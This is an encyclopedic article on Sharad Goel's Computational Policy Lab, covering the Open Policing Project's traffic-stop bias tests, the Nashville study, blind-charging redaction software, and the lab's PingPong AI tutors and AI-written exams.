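# Sharad Goel and the Stanford Computational Policy Lab

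## How the lab was founded, staffed and moved to Harvard

The Stanford Computational Policy Lab is a university research group that applies data science to criminal justice and other public problems. Sharad Goel, an applied mathematician, founded it in Stanford's School of Engineering. He moved to Harvard Kennedy School, Harvard's school of public policy, in 2021, and the group now works from there as the Computational Policy Lab. Its researchers, engineers and journalists compile large public datasets, write software for prosecutors and public defenders, and run experiments to test whether the software has any effect.

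Most of the lab's criminal justice work covers four areas. The Open Policing Project is a national collection of traffic-stop records. In blind charging, a prosecutor makes an initial charging decision from a report with race-related information removed. The lab also texts defendants reminders of their court dates and studies pretrial risk assessment, which uses statistics to score how likely a defendant is to miss court or be rearrested if released before trial. The lab has no connection with the similarly named Law and Policy Lab at Stanford Law School.

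### Origins

Goel studied mathematics at the University of Chicago and took a master's degree in computer science and a doctorate in applied mathematics at Cornell. He then worked at Yahoo Labs and at Microsoft Research in New York before joining Stanford's department of management science and engineering in 2014. His field is computational social science, which uses large datasets and statistical computing to study social questions. Bay (2017) reported in *Law, Order & Algorithms* that Goel had recently worked on police stops, ways to detect discrimination, elections and online privacy.

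The lab grew out of Goel's research on discrimination in stop-and-frisk, the police practice of stopping people on suspicion and patting them down for weapons. He had published this research before he came to Stanford, and James Hamilton, who directs Stanford's journalism program, had read it. Hamilton had just founded a computational journalism lab with Cheryl Phillips, formerly the data innovation editor at *The Seattle Times*, and he suggested she contact Goel. Phillips and Goel had lunch, which led to the Open Policing Project, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *A Roadmap Breathes New Life into News That’s Local and Impactful*. Phillips's students were filing records requests by early 2015, while Goel put together a small team of engineers.

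The lab also took over a project area on prosecution from CodeX, a Stanford center for law and computing, according to Stanford Law School's *Smart Prosecution*. Researchers can use public records to study traffic stops without the consent of the police, but they need a prosecutor's consent to change how that prosecutor reads case files.

The lab's founding year is uncertain, but it was running by 2018 and probably began that year or not long before. Alex Chohlas-Wood has led it in various roles since 2018, according to NYU Steinhardt's *Alex Chohlas-Wood*, and its report on traffic stops in Nashville is dated November 2018. Bay described Goel's posts and teaching in February 2017 without mentioning a lab, which is weak evidence that none existed yet. Stanford Law School invited the public to a lunch to meet the School of Engineering's "new" lab, but the event listing is undated.

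The lab's stated mission has hardly changed since. At both Stanford and Harvard, the Computational Policy Lab has promised to "tackle pressing issues in criminal justice, education, voting rights, and beyond" by studying the effects of policy at large scale and building algorithms that guide high-stakes decisions. Its 24 code repositories on GitHub include materials for studies of other topics, such as errors in election polls and the number of surveillance cameras, estimated from street-level photographs.

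### The people and the course

The Computational Policy Lab hired staff to maintain software that a prosecutor's office would still use every day after the related paper was published. University research groups usually consist of a professor and some doctoral students, who are rewarded for publishing papers. Joe Nudell, the lab's lead engineer, had built analytics systems at the file-storage company Dropbox. Madison Coots was a staff data scientist before she started a doctorate at Harvard Kennedy School. Johann Gaebler had worked at the American Civil Liberties Union before his doctorate. The lab's published biographies also include those of Julian Nyarko, a Stanford law professor who applies computational methods to legal questions, and Ravi Shroff, a New York University statistician who works on criminal justice and child welfare.

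Journalist Phoebe Barghouty, one of the students who sent the first records requests, later became the go-between for government agencies and the lab's data scientists. Phillips arranged training sessions in Chicago and Phoenix, where more than 150 reporters learned to analyze policing data for themselves.

Goel was at first the lab's executive director, according to Boston Review's *Sharad Goel*. Chohlas-Wood, a former director of analytics at the New York City Police Department, was the lab's deputy director when San Francisco's district attorney announced the first blind-charging pilot, and later became its executive director. He also earned a Stanford doctorate in computational social science and is now an assistant professor at New York University.

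Undergraduates joined the lab through a fellowship in Goel's department, which gave them a quarter-long research project mentored by the lab, according to Stanford University's *Computational Policy Lab*. Students also joined through Goel's course "Law, Order & Algorithms". In spring 2017, students in the course with backgrounds in statistics, computer science, law or public policy worked in teams directly with criminal justice agencies to produce research that would affect policy.

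Goel took the course with him to Harvard, where teams of three to five students write a research paper of about ten pages on the fairness of a human or algorithmic decision, which can be outside criminal justice. The syllabus, *Law, Order, and Algorithms*, pairs law with computation. For instance, one class covers the case law on reasonable suspicion, and the next covers its statistics. Goel credits Chohlas-Wood, Coots, Phillips, Nyarko and Shroff, among others, with helping to develop the materials.

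### Where the projects enter a criminal case

A criminal case in the United States often begins with a traffic stop, during which an officer may issue a warning or a citation, search the car, or make an arrest. The Open Policing Project looks for patterns across millions of these stops and does not intervene in individual cases.

After an arrest, the police send a report to the local prosecutor (in California, the county's district attorney). The prosecutor then decides whether to file charges, and blind charging is used at this step. Jeff Reisig, the district attorney of Yolo County, told GCN (2021) that this was the most important decision in the criminal justice system, and prosecutors make it with very little outside control.

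If the prosecutor goes ahead with the case, a judge must decide where the defendant will wait for trial. The judge can release the defendant, with or without conditions, or set bail, money the defendant can lose by not returning to court. A defendant who cannot pay stays in jail. In making this decision, the judge may consult a pretrial risk assessment score.

A series of court dates follows. Stanford Impact Labs' *Can Technology Play a Role in Reducing Pretrial Incarceration?* explains that most of the hearings are procedural and can seem pointless to the person who has to attend them. But if the person misses one, the judge can issue a bench warrant for their arrest, and even a routine traffic stop can then end in jail. The lab sends text reminders in the days before each hearing.

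All of these projects therefore concern people who have not yet been convicted in the case at hand. American jails hold about half a million such people on any given day, which costs local governments $13.6 billion a year, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Reducing Pretrial Incarceration with Open-Source Technology*.

### How a partnership works

A public agency supplies data or a place to test a tool. The lab builds the tool, helps install it and studies the results. The agency pays no fee. In Arnold Ventures' *Could AI Help Make Prosecutors' Decisions Race-Blind?*, Chohlas-Wood said that prosecutors' offices could adopt the blind-charging software for free. The Yolo County District Attorney's Office's *Race Blind Charging* (2022) reports that the office's staff still spent hundreds of hours fitting the software into their case management system. Finally, the lab releases the tool as open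 source, so that anyone may read, reuse and adapt the code. The court-reminder app is open source, and in early 2022 the lab was working to make its redaction software open source too.

The arrangement has two weaknesses. First, the team that builds a tool also judges whether it works, and would naturally like to find that it does. For its blind-charging experiment, the lab planned to pre-register its analysis, recording it publicly before the results were in, which leaves less room to pick a flattering comparison afterwards. Second, prosecutors choose whether to take part. They are often wary of research, Chohlas-Wood told Arnold Ventures, because it can turn into a study of their own decisions. The offices that volunteer may well be the ones already most concerned about fairness, so a tool could have a smaller or larger effect there than in an office that refused.

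### Randomized trials

The lab prefers to test its tools with randomized trials, in which chance decides who or what gets the intervention, so that later differences can be attributed to it. Suppose, for example, that a public defender, a lawyer the government provides for people who cannot afford one, sent court reminders only to clients who asked for them. Those clients are probably better organized than the others, or have steadier phone service, and would miss fewer hearings even without reminders. Comparing the two groups would therefore overstate the reminders' effect.

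Random assignment removes that problem because it divides organized and disorganized clients roughly equally between the two groups, along with clients who differ in ways nobody recorded. In the trial that Harvard Kennedy School describes, the researchers randomly assigned 5,709 public defender clients, about half to receive reminders and the rest to receive none. For blind charging, the researchers randomize cases rather than people. A simulated coin flip assigns each incoming case to ordinary or blind review, and the researchers compare the charging decisions.

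Such trials have to be large because the two groups are only roughly equal. If a share $p$ of people in both groups would get a bench warrant, and each group has $n$ people, the gap between the two observed shares varies by chance with a standard error of about $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}$. If $p$ is one in eight and each group has 2,850 people, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, so a true effect of two or three points would probably show. With 285 people in each group, the standard error is about 2.8 points, and the same effect would be indistinguishable from chance variation.

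Even a large trial measures an effect only in the place and period where it ran. Some questions can't be studied with a trial at all. Researchers can't randomly assign a driver's race, so the work on police stops has to rely on statistical tests of records of what officers did.

### Money

Published figures for the lab's funding are scarce. NYU Steinhardt names six backers of Chohlas-Wood's work: the MacArthur Foundation, Arnold Ventures, Microsoft's Justice Reform Initiative, the Heising-Simons Foundation, J-PAL North America and Stanford Impact Labs. Stanford Impact Labs, a Stanford program that finances teams of academics and practitioners, has made two investments in the lab at its "Test Solutions" stage. One, in 2020, was for the court-reminder work, and the other was for a project listed in Stanford Impact Labs' *Charles Dorison* as "Evaluating and Scaling Race-blind Charging". The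 program doesn't give the amount of either investment.

Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy with a large criminal justice program, lists a $271,100 grant to Harvard for a trial running from 2024 to 2026, with Goel as principal investigator (Arnold Ventures, 2025). The trial tests whether financial assistance to defendants in Santa Clara County improves court attendance and reduces jailing for missed dates. *Blind Justice RCT* lists a 2023–2025 grant from Arnold Ventures for the blind-charging trial but doesn't give the amount. Several of the most favorable accounts of the lab's work, including the origin story above, come from organizations that fund it.

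### The move to Harvard

Harvard Kennedy School appointed Goel a professor, effective July 1, 2021. Sources differ on who ran the Stanford lab after that. The school introduced him in the present tense as the lab's founder and faculty director, but the Shorenstein Center's *Welcoming New Faculty and Congratulating Director Nancy Gibbs*, published as the academic year began, said he had held the post "prior to joining". In January 2022, the Yolo County District Attorney's Office identified Chohlas-Wood as the Stanford lab's executive director.

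These accounts can be reconciled, since a lab can have a faculty director and an executive director at the same time. Chohlas-Wood most likely managed the Stanford operation day to day, whether or not Goel formally kept his title. The lab then stopped using the Stanford name. By 2023 Harvard was the recipient of the lab's blind-charging grant, and the lab is now based at the Shorenstein Center, the Kennedy School's center on media and politics.

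Goel and Chohlas-Wood now co-direct the lab. Chohlas-Wood works from New York, where he also leads his own lab. Charlotte Tuminelli, who previously directed a Kennedy School program on evidence in policymaking, is executive director. In July 2026 the lab's website listed 23 people: these three directors, three engineers and 17 researchers. Phillips and Nyarko were still on the list, so the lab has kept its tie to Stanford since the move.

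### PingPong and the work on education

The lab's mission statement included education from the start, and at Harvard it became a main area of work. Goel first tried an AI tutor called StatGPT in his own courses. It answered questions about course concepts but had instructions not to give away the answers to problem sets. He and developers from the lab then turned it into PingPong, a separate web platform on which teachers build their own AI chatbots. Harvard Kennedy School says the name comes from the back-and-forth between user and bot.

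An instructor sets up a PingPong bot by writing its instructions and uploading course documents for it to draw on. Students can talk to it at any hour, and the instructor can read the conversations to see where they get stuck. The underlying model comes from outside the lab; the Shorenstein Center's *Computational Policy Lab* mentions OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example. The bots are also used for more than tutoring. At one Kennedy School orientation, all incoming and returning students debated with them to practice disagreeing constructively. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences has been piloting the platform, and its guide, *PingPong*, suggests bots that play a negotiating counterpart, a patient for medical students to diagnose, or an official who needs a briefing.

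A trial could show whether students learn more, which wide use and students' gratitude do not. In December 2024 the Computational Policy Lab (2024) was recruiting college instructors for a study outside Harvard. It offered them a $1,000 honorarium and a free "virtual tutor" for their students, and particularly wanted teachers of mathematics, computer science, statistics and economics.

The following spring, lab members ran a field study in American colleges on a different question, whether AI can write good exams. In *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025), Isley, Gilbert and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3-mini the syllabus and past assignments for each class and had it write one multiple-choice question at a time. The same model marked each question good or bad, and the marked questions were added to the prompt as examples. Once there were 20 good questions, a final round of judging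 removed any with doubtful answers and kept the ten hardest.

In 71 classes, 1,208 students took these exams. Another 478 students, in 20 statistics classes, took questions that human experts had written for an Advanced Placement practice exam, a standardized test of college-level material for high school students. Isley and colleagues compared the two sets with a standard model from educational testing, in which the probability that a student of ability $\theta$ answers correctly is

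$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\theta-\beta)}}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the question's difficulty and $\alpha$ its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger students from weaker ones. The AI's questions were somewhat easier on average and somewhat more discriminating than the experts', and about as good overall. A test that all the students had taken at the start of the semester put both groups on one scale of ability. But the exams were not assigned to classes at random. Only statistics classes received the human-written questions and all other classes received the AI's, so some of the difference between the two sets may come from the subjects taught.

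## The Open Policing Project and the study of traffic stops in Nashville

American police stop more than 20 million motorists a year, but the United States has no national record of these stops. Each state patrol and city police department keeps its own files in its own format. The Open Policing Project set out to collect, standardize and publish the files so that anyone could study how race affects whom the police stop and search.

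### Building the dataset

Starting in 2015, Phillips's students and the lab's staff sent public records requests to all 50 state patrol agencies and more than 100 city police departments, including those of the 100 largest cities. They asked for a separate record of every stop since 2005. Thirty-three states and 56 cities supplied data. Several others never answered repeated requests. According to the Stanford Open Policing Project's *Findings*, some states do not record drivers' race, and some that do record it do not always release it.

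The files needed a lot of cleaning. In some places each row was a violation rather than a stop, so a driver cited for both speeding and an expired registration appeared twice. North Carolina's records had an implausible cluster of stops at exactly midnight, probably because "00:00" stood for a missing time. In Texas, state troopers had recorded many Hispanic drivers as white. Only 37% of drivers with typically Hispanic surnames appeared as Hispanic in the Texas data, compared with 70% in Colorado and 79% in Arizona. The researchers relabeled Texas drivers with these surnames as Hispanic if the files listed them as white or gave no race, which added about 1.9 million stops of Hispanic drivers.

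By 2020 the collection held about 255 million stops, but many records were too incomplete for a study of race. Pierson, Simoiu and colleagues limited the project's main study, *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops across the United States* (2020), to stops of white, Black and Hispanic drivers from 2011 to 2018 in places with usable data. That left 94,778,505 stops by 21 state patrols and 35 city police departments. (The project's website still gives 29 cities, the count in an earlier draft.) California's state patrol alone made more than a fifth of these stops, so the dataset is not a representative sample of the country.

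### Testing for bias in stops

State patrols made 0.10 stops a year per Black resident and 0.07 per white resident. City police made 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. Both stopped Hispanic residents at lower rates than white residents. These rates can't establish whether the police discriminate, because the records cover only drivers who were stopped. The records don't include how many Black and white drivers were on the road, how far they drove or how often they broke traffic laws.

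The veil-of-darkness test, which Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway published in 2006, avoids this problem. Officers can see a driver's race more easily in daylight, so if race influences their decisions, Black drivers should make up a larger share of stopped drivers in daylight than after dark. Researchers compare stops made at the same time of day, because who is driving and how the police patrol vary by hour. At 7 p.m., for example, it is light in summer and dark in winter. Grogger and Ridgeway's study covered about 8,000 drivers in Oakland, California, too few for a firm conclusion, according to Stanford News' *Black drivers get pulled over by police less at night* (2020).

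To illustrate the test, Pierson and colleagues examined 112,938 stops of Black and white drivers by the Texas State Patrol between 7:00 and 7:45 p.m. They split the stops into 15-minute windows and dropped those made between sunset and dusk, when it is neither light nor dark. About 25% of the drivers stopped right before sunset were Black, compared with about 20% of those stopped just after dusk, according to NYU's *Black drivers more likely to be stopped by police*.

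The obvious objection is the season. Holding the hour fixed does not hold the date fixed, and if Black drivers make up a smaller share of evening traffic in winter, the test will find bias where there is none. In a draft of the study, Pierson, Simoiu and colleagues (2019) called this perhaps the most important caveat. For the published version they limited the national test to two 60-day windows each year, centered on the start and end of daylight saving time. When the clocks change, 7 p.m. can go from dark to light overnight, while the season hardly moves. They then fitted a model of the form

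$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\alpha d+f(t)+\gamma_g+\delta_p,$$

where $P$ is the probability that a stopped driver is Black and $d$ is 1 after dark and 0 in daylight. The other terms adjust for the time of day $t$, the location $g$ and whether the stop came in the spring or fall window $p$. A negative $\alpha$ means that Black drivers make up a smaller share of stops after dark. The estimates were −0.033 for state patrols and −0.039 for city police. Pierson and colleagues also tried two dozen versions of the model, and $\alpha$ was negative and statistically significant in all of them.

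These effects are small. With $\alpha$ at −0.033, a Black share of 25% in daylight would fall to about 24.4% after dark, compared with a five-point drop in Texas. The Texas figures come from the simpler test, which does not adjust for season. The 2019 draft also used that test, and its state-patrol estimate was about three times as large as the one in the published study. The underlying data changed too, so the two estimates aren't directly comparable, but adjusting for season probably explains a good part of the difference. The city estimate did not shrink in the same way.

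A small effect doesn't imply that there is little discrimination, however. Street lamps let officers see drivers at night, which weakens the contrast the test depends on. Broken tail lights are also easier to spot after dark, and if they are more common on Black drivers' cars, they would raise the Black share of night stops and hide some bias. The researchers could not exclude such stops because many agencies did not consistently record the reason for a stop. The test could also overstate bias if Black and white drivers respond differently to darkness. It leaves out Hispanic drivers, whose ethnicity officers often can't see even in daylight.

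### Testing for bias in searches

Only eight state patrols and six city forces had records detailed enough to study how officers decide whom to search for contraband, such as drugs or weapons. These agencies searched Black and Hispanic drivers about twice as often as white drivers. That could reflect bias or differences in how often each group carries contraband.

The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test in the 1950s to separate the two explanations. It compares how often searches of each group succeed, rather than how often officers search each group. If officers find contraband on searched Hispanic drivers less often than on searched white drivers, they are presumably searching Hispanic drivers on weaker evidence.

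The outcome test can mislead because search success rates can differ between groups even when officers apply a single standard. Suppose half the drivers in each of two groups have a 5% chance of carrying contraband. The other half have a 75% chance in the first group and a 50% chance in the second. Officers can tell the types apart, and they search everyone whose risk is above 10%. They find contraband in 75% of searches in the first group and 50% in the second. The outcome test would indicate bias against the second group, although officers used the same threshold for both.

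This is the problem of infra-marginality, which also complicates comparisons of pretrial risk scores. If $p$ is a driver's risk and $t$ is the threshold above which officers search, the success rate is the average of $p$ among drivers with $p>t$. Discrimination is a difference in $t$, but the average also depends on how far above $t$ the riskiest drivers are. The error can also hide bias. Suppose that the riskier half of the second group had a 95% chance of carrying contraband, the other half had a 5% chance, and officers searched everyone. They would succeed 50% of the time, the same rate as if they searched only the riskier half of a group in which that half had a 50% chance. The rates would match even though officers searched low-risk drivers only in the second group.

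The economists Knowles, Persico and Todd defended the outcome test in 2001 by arguing that drivers respond to the police. If officers search one type of driver often, those drivers will carry contraband less often, until the success rate of searches equals the threshold and the problem disappears. Engel and Tillyer objected that this argument assumes every driver knows exactly how likely a search is, and that drivers and officers act rationally on what they know.

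Goel and two doctoral students, Camelia Simoiu and Sam Corbett-Davies, published a different method, the threshold test, in 2017. It uses the search rate and the success rate to estimate the search threshold $t$ directly. In the model, an officer uses everything visible at a stop to estimate the probability that the driver has contraband, and searches if that probability exceeds a threshold for the driver's race and location. A lower threshold for one group means that officers search its members on less evidence. A 2018 version cut the computing time from hours to minutes, according to the Stanford Open Policing Project.

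The researchers have two numbers for each group in each county, its search rate and its success rate, but their model has three unknowns: the threshold, the share of drivers who carry contraband, and how easily officers can tell those drivers from others. They therefore assume a particular mathematical shape for the distribution of risk and assume that moving from one county to another shifts every group's risk in the same way. With those restrictions, they can determine the thresholds by combining data from many counties.

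Pierson and colleagues obtained these results, averaged across the states and cities:

| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| State patrols: stopped drivers searched | 1.9% | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| State patrols: searches finding contraband | 32.0% | 29.4% | 24.3% |
| State patrols: estimated threshold | 20.9% | 16.0% | 13.9% |
| City police: stopped drivers searched | 3.9% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| City police: searches finding contraband | 18.2% | 13.9% | 11.0% |
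| City police: estimated threshold | 10.0% | 5.0% | 4.6% |

For Hispanic drivers, both tests point to bias. For Black drivers, the outcome test is ambiguous because searches succeed less often on average than for white drivers, but the rates are often similar within individual counties and precincts. The threshold test shows a clear double standard, especially in cities, where officers searched Black drivers at about half the level of suspicion they required for white drivers. In the model, a small number of Black drivers who are very likely to be carrying contraband raise the success rate and hide the many searches made on weak evidence.

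This finding depends on the model's assumptions. The researchers got nearly identical thresholds when they tightened and loosened their starting assumptions about the parameters, but they always assumed the same shape for the distribution of risk. They acknowledge that the data alone cannot determine the thresholds. Officers might also search on less evidence when they suspect something more serious, such as a large quantity of drugs. If they suspect this more often of Black and Hispanic drivers, the thresholds would differ without any double standard. The model also assumes that officers judge risk correctly on average, so an officer who sincerely overestimates the risk that Black drivers are carrying contraband would appear to apply a lower threshold to them.

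The test can also miss discrimination. An officer who uses race itself to estimate a driver's risk, which the law forbids in most circumstances, would pass the test if he then applied the same threshold to everyone.

### Marijuana legalization

Colorado and Washington legalized recreational marijuana in December 2012, which removed a common reason for searching cars. The researchers found that search rates then dropped sharply in both states but not in 12 states where marijuana remained illegal. In a model covering all 14 states, legalization cut the odds of a search by about 60% for white and Black drivers and by half for Hispanic drivers. In the first year, police in Colorado and Washington searched about a third fewer drivers who turned out to have no contraband.

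Because officers had been searching Black and Hispanic drivers more often, the drop in searches narrowed the absolute gap in search rates. The relative gap remained, as did the gap in search thresholds. Legalization therefore spared many people a search but did not make officers more even-handed. The comparison covers only two states, but the timing of the drop makes legalization by far the most likely cause.

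### Reporters and the police in Los Angeles

Stanford News reports that the nonprofit newsroom InvestigateWest, with the project's help, covered bias in searches of Native Americans, and that the Washington State Patrol responded by reviewing its practices and adding training. *Los Angeles Times* reporters worked with the lab to show that the city's police searched minority drivers far more often than white drivers. The Computational Policy Lab's *Open Policing Project* credits that story with leading the department to promise publicly to cut back on these stops. LAist's *LAPD keeps stopping Black Angelenos at higher rates* (2026) reports that the disparity persists and that many of these stops end without a ticket or an arrest.

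### The Nashville study

In Nashville, the lab worked for the city. In October 2016, Gideon's Army, a local community group, reported that police made more stops of Black drivers each year than the city had Black residents of driving age. The police department replied that it sent officers where crime was high. In February 2017, an officer shot and killed a Black man, Jocques Clemmons, after a traffic stop. According to *Reevaluating Traffic Stops in Nashville*, a report by the Policing Project at New York University's law school, the mayor's office then asked the group to examine whether stops were an effective way to fight crime. The lab did the statistical work for the study.

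In *An Analysis of the Metropolitan Nashville Police Department's Traffic Stop Practices*, Chohlas-Wood, Goel and colleagues (2018) counted about 246,000 stops in 2017, one for every two residents of driving age. Officers made 623 stops per 1,000 Black residents of driving age and 433 per 1,000 white ones, a gap of 44%. The gap was 24% for moving violations, such as speeding, and 68% for non-moving violations, such as a broken tail light or an expired registration. Non-moving violations made up 45% of all stops.

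The department's explanation was partly right. Officers made more stops in areas with more reported crime, and areas with similar crime had similar stop rates whether or not their residents were mostly white. To allow for this, the researchers compared Black and white stop rates within each of the city's 65 police zones. The gap for non-moving violations fell from 68% to 37%, with a 95% confidence interval of 18% to 59%. They could not determine what caused the remaining gap. Officers may have been biased, Black drivers may have had more broken lights, or the zones may have been too large to capture differences between neighborhoods. The study also had to compare stops with the number of residents rather than the number of drivers on the road.

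Even the part of the disparity that location explains is hard to defend if the stops do not reduce crime, and Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found no sign that they did. Between 2014 and 2017, the stop rate fell by more than 40% while rates of serious crime held roughly steady. An improving economy could have masked a rise in crime caused by fewer stops, so they also compared stops and crime week by week in about 2,000 small areas. Because commanders usually met on Fridays to plan the next week's patrols, the researchers adjusted for the previous week's crimes and stops, then treated the remaining variation in stops as if it were random. They found that weeks with more stops did not have less crime.

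This second analysis could miss a real deterrent effect if commanders sent extra officers to an area during a crime wave, because stops and crime would then rise together. The main estimate did show slightly more crime in weeks with more stops, possibly for this reason. The researchers conceded that patrols can change midweek and called their assumption "reasonable, though admittedly imperfect".

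Stops rarely caught serious offenders. Only 1.6% ended in a custodial arrest, often for drugs or a license violation. Officers made an arrest or found contraband in 2.2% of stops for non-moving violations, compared with 16% of investigatory stops, which require a specific suspicion of crime. Just 125 officers made half of all non-moving stops. The researchers estimated that cutting such stops by 90% would prevent about 100,000 stops a year and reduce the overall racial gap from 44% to 28%.

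In the Nashville study, the researchers did not test searches for bias because the department had classified them inconsistently. The national study still included Nashville in its search tests of six cities, so there is some reason for caution about its city results.

### What happened after the report

Police in Nashville made 204,400 stops in 2018, 55,667 in 2019 and about 31,520 in 2020, according to WPLN News' *Nashville police report major drop in traffic stops*. The Computational Policy Lab says that after its study the department cut stops by roughly 75%, with no associated rise in serious crime. WPLN's figures are consistent with a drop of about that size, but the study can't explain all of the decline, because stops had been falling since 2012, when officers made more than 445,000, according to the Nashville Community Oversight Board's *Traffic Stop Policy Advisory Report Proposal*.

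It is also disputed when stops fell most steeply. The oversight board's staff placed the steepest fall in the months after the November 2018 report. In *Traffic Safety Impacts of Reduced Police–motorist Interactions*, a 2026 study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Chaudhary, Tison and Solomon dated it to August 2018, before the report came out. Their average of 2,858 stops a month after the drop is well below the board's figure of 4,871 for early 2019, so their stop data may be incomplete.

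Some people inside the department supported the report. As recently as 2016, the department used training slides to teach cadets to "GET A YES ANSWER" when they asked drivers for permission to search. It rewrote the course in 2018 to focus on unsafe driving, a change WPLN News attributes to the Policing Project's findings. Public anger over police shootings added to the pressure for change. But every year, officers still stopped and searched Black drivers at higher rates, so most of the benefit came from stopping fewer drivers overall.

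Fewer stops might also mean more dangerous roads. In October 2019 a police captain reported that fatal crashes were up 25% from the year before, and the Nashville Community Oversight Board's staff proposed a study of whether the change in policing was responsible. Chaudhary and colleagues later examined monthly crashes from January 2015 to February 2020, just before the pandemic. They projected the earlier trend forward and compared it with what happened after stops fell. Fatal and serious-injury crashes were 8% below the projection, a difference well within what chance could produce, and crashes with known injuries were almost exactly as projected. Total reported crashes were 3% higher than projected, and speed-related crashes were 10% lower.

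The foundation's researchers wanted to compare each city with a similar one where stops had held steady, but they found almost none. Without such control cities, they cannot rule out that the loss of enforcement increased serious crashes in Nashville and something else offset the increase. Serious crashes did exceed the projections by 15% in Minneapolis and 22% in Philadelphia, but stops in those cities fell just as the pandemic was changing how people drove.

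## Blind charging and the removal of race from police reports

Prosecutors base charging decisions largely on the written police report, so blind charging has to hide the suspect's race in that report. This requires removing explicit mentions of race, such as the word "Black", as well as details from which a reader could guess it, such as names and neighborhoods.

### The two-stage review

*Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure the lab designed for its first partner office. On the first working morning after the suspect is in jail, the prosecutor reads a redacted version of the police report's narrative of what happened, before talking to the police or opening the full file. The prosecutor also sees the proposed charges, any confiscated property, and the sex, age, height and weight of the people involved. The prosecutor then chooses "charge", "probably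 charge", "probably discharge" or "discharge", and gives a brief reason.

A day or two later, the same prosecutor reviews everything, including the unredacted report and any photographs or video, and makes the final decision. If it differs from the first decision, the prosecutor must explain the change in writing. The lab included this second stage because photographs and video can be decisive evidence and are hard to redact usefully. Prosecutors therefore usually know the suspect's race when they make the final decision. The only safeguards against its influence at that stage are their earlier decision and the requirement to explain a change.

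### bc1 and the first pilots

The lab's 2019 redaction program, bc1, worked mostly by matching text against prewritten patterns. It had a list of every street in the county, for example, but removed a street name only if a number came before it or a word such as "road" came after it. Otherwise it would have deleted every "main" along with Main Street. Similar rules removed "Black" from "Black male" but left "black car" alone.

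bc1 found people's names using the report's own list of those involved and named entity recognition, a technique for locating names in ordinary text. It removed officers' names too, since a prosecutor might remember where an officer works. It replaced each name with a label such as "[Victim 1]" so that the reader could still follow who did what. On 30 narratives that a team member had redacted by hand, bc1 caught 97% of what it should have removed, and 93% of its redactions were correct.

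The Computational Policy Lab piloted the program in the district attorneys' offices of San Francisco and Yolo County. Yolo built blind charging into its case management system in 2021 and used it for most cases. *Blind Justice* covers an earlier pilot, which began around September 2019 in an office the paper does not name. The dates and the earlier research on the office suggest it was San Francisco's.

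The researchers first tested whether a reader could still guess a suspect's race. They measured this with the AUC, which here is the probability that a guesser ranks a random case with a Black suspect above a random case without one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Guesser | Information available | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model | Alleged crime only | 0.63 |
| Team member, one report at a time | Redacted report | 0.65 |
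| Team member, comparing pairs | Redacted report | 0.70 |
| Statistical model | Redacted report | 0.75 |
| Statistical model | Full file, except stated race | 0.92 |

A prosecutor has to know the alleged crime, so 0.63 is roughly the lowest score that redaction could achieve. The human reader did not score significantly higher, but that reader was a single member of the research team who had practiced on 15 reports. The model used cues in the same redacted text that the reader missed, and an experienced local prosecutor might notice them too. The lab's website describes the redaction as "close to the theoretical limit", which is hard to reconcile with the model's score of 0.75.

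The researchers had more trouble measuring the effect on charging. They randomly selected up to 20 felony cases a day for blind review, but a supervisor could reassign cases and prosecutors could skip the blind stage. Prosecutors completed just over 400 blind reviews, out of about 4,000 cases in the study. They filed charges in 57% of the cases that had a blind review and 52% of the others. After adjusting for differences between the cases, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues estimated that blind review multiplied the odds of a charge by 0.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 1.4, which includes large effects in both directions. Before adjustment, the charging rate among Hispanic suspects was 68% with a blind review and 51% without, but after adjustment the researchers could not establish that redaction affected Hispanic suspects differently from white suspects.

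Even a much larger pilot in this office would probably have shown no reduction in bias, because there was no evident bias for blinding to remove. The researchers modeled six years of the office's earlier decisions and found no statistically significant difference in how often prosecutors charged Black, Hispanic and white suspects in similar cases. The pilot showed that an office could run blind charging, but it could not show that blind charging makes decisions fairer.

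It also showed that prosecutors reversed their first decision in 144 of 416 cases, usually from charging to dismissing. New evidence may well explain most of these reversals.

### California's mandate

California's legislature unanimously passed AB 2778 in 2022, before there was evidence that blind charging had an effect. The law, modeled on the Yolo system, requires blind charging in every office that prosecutes felonies or misdemeanors. The state's justice department issued guidelines in January 2024, and the duty to redact began a year later.

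The Commission on State Mandates' *Race-Blind Charging, 24-TC-07* (2026) describes what the law requires. Offices must remove three "direct means" of identifying the race of suspects, victims and witnesses: stated race or ethnicity, first and last names, and skin color or complexion. They may do this by hand or by computer, and must redact at least the report's narrative. A prosecutor who does not know the redacted facts then decides whether to charge the case, but not which charges to bring. The case then gets a full review, and the office must record any change in the decision, with the reason, and disclose it on request once the case is over. Counties must also collect data on the process for researchers.

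Prosecutors' offices may exempt ten kinds of cases from blind charging, including homicides, hate crimes, gang crimes, domestic violence, sex crimes and fights captured on video. In many of these cases, the prosecutor needs evidence from outside the police report, and in a hate crime, race may be part of the offense.

Compliance was patchy at first. Law360 (2025) reported that several offices blamed a lack of money or problems with their computer systems. Katz (2025) reported in *Implementation of Race-Blind Charging* that Los Angeles County had scheduled its start for the end of February 2025, two months late. The lab's researchers surveyed California's 58 county prosecutors early that year, and 29 said they used the lab's software, while 17 said they used something else. Seven did not reply, and five said they were not complying, including San Francisco, where the lab had first tried the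 idea.

The San Bernardino County District Attorney built an internal system after concluding that sending reports to an outside academic institution did not appear to comply with data-security laws. The lab's application runs on Microsoft's cloud service for governments and deletes all report data within four hours.

### How bc2 works

bc1 needed custom rules for each place's street names and report formats. Because California has about 600 law enforcement agencies, the lab replaced bc1 with bc2, which uses large language models and needs no local rules.

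Police reports range from clean digital files to scans of handwritten statements. A Microsoft text-recognition service first converts each document to plain text. The language model GPT-4.1 then extracts the narrative passages from the surrounding forms, headers and boilerplate. In a test on 3,140 records, this step recovered the entire narrative in the typical record and at least 90% of it in nine records out of ten.

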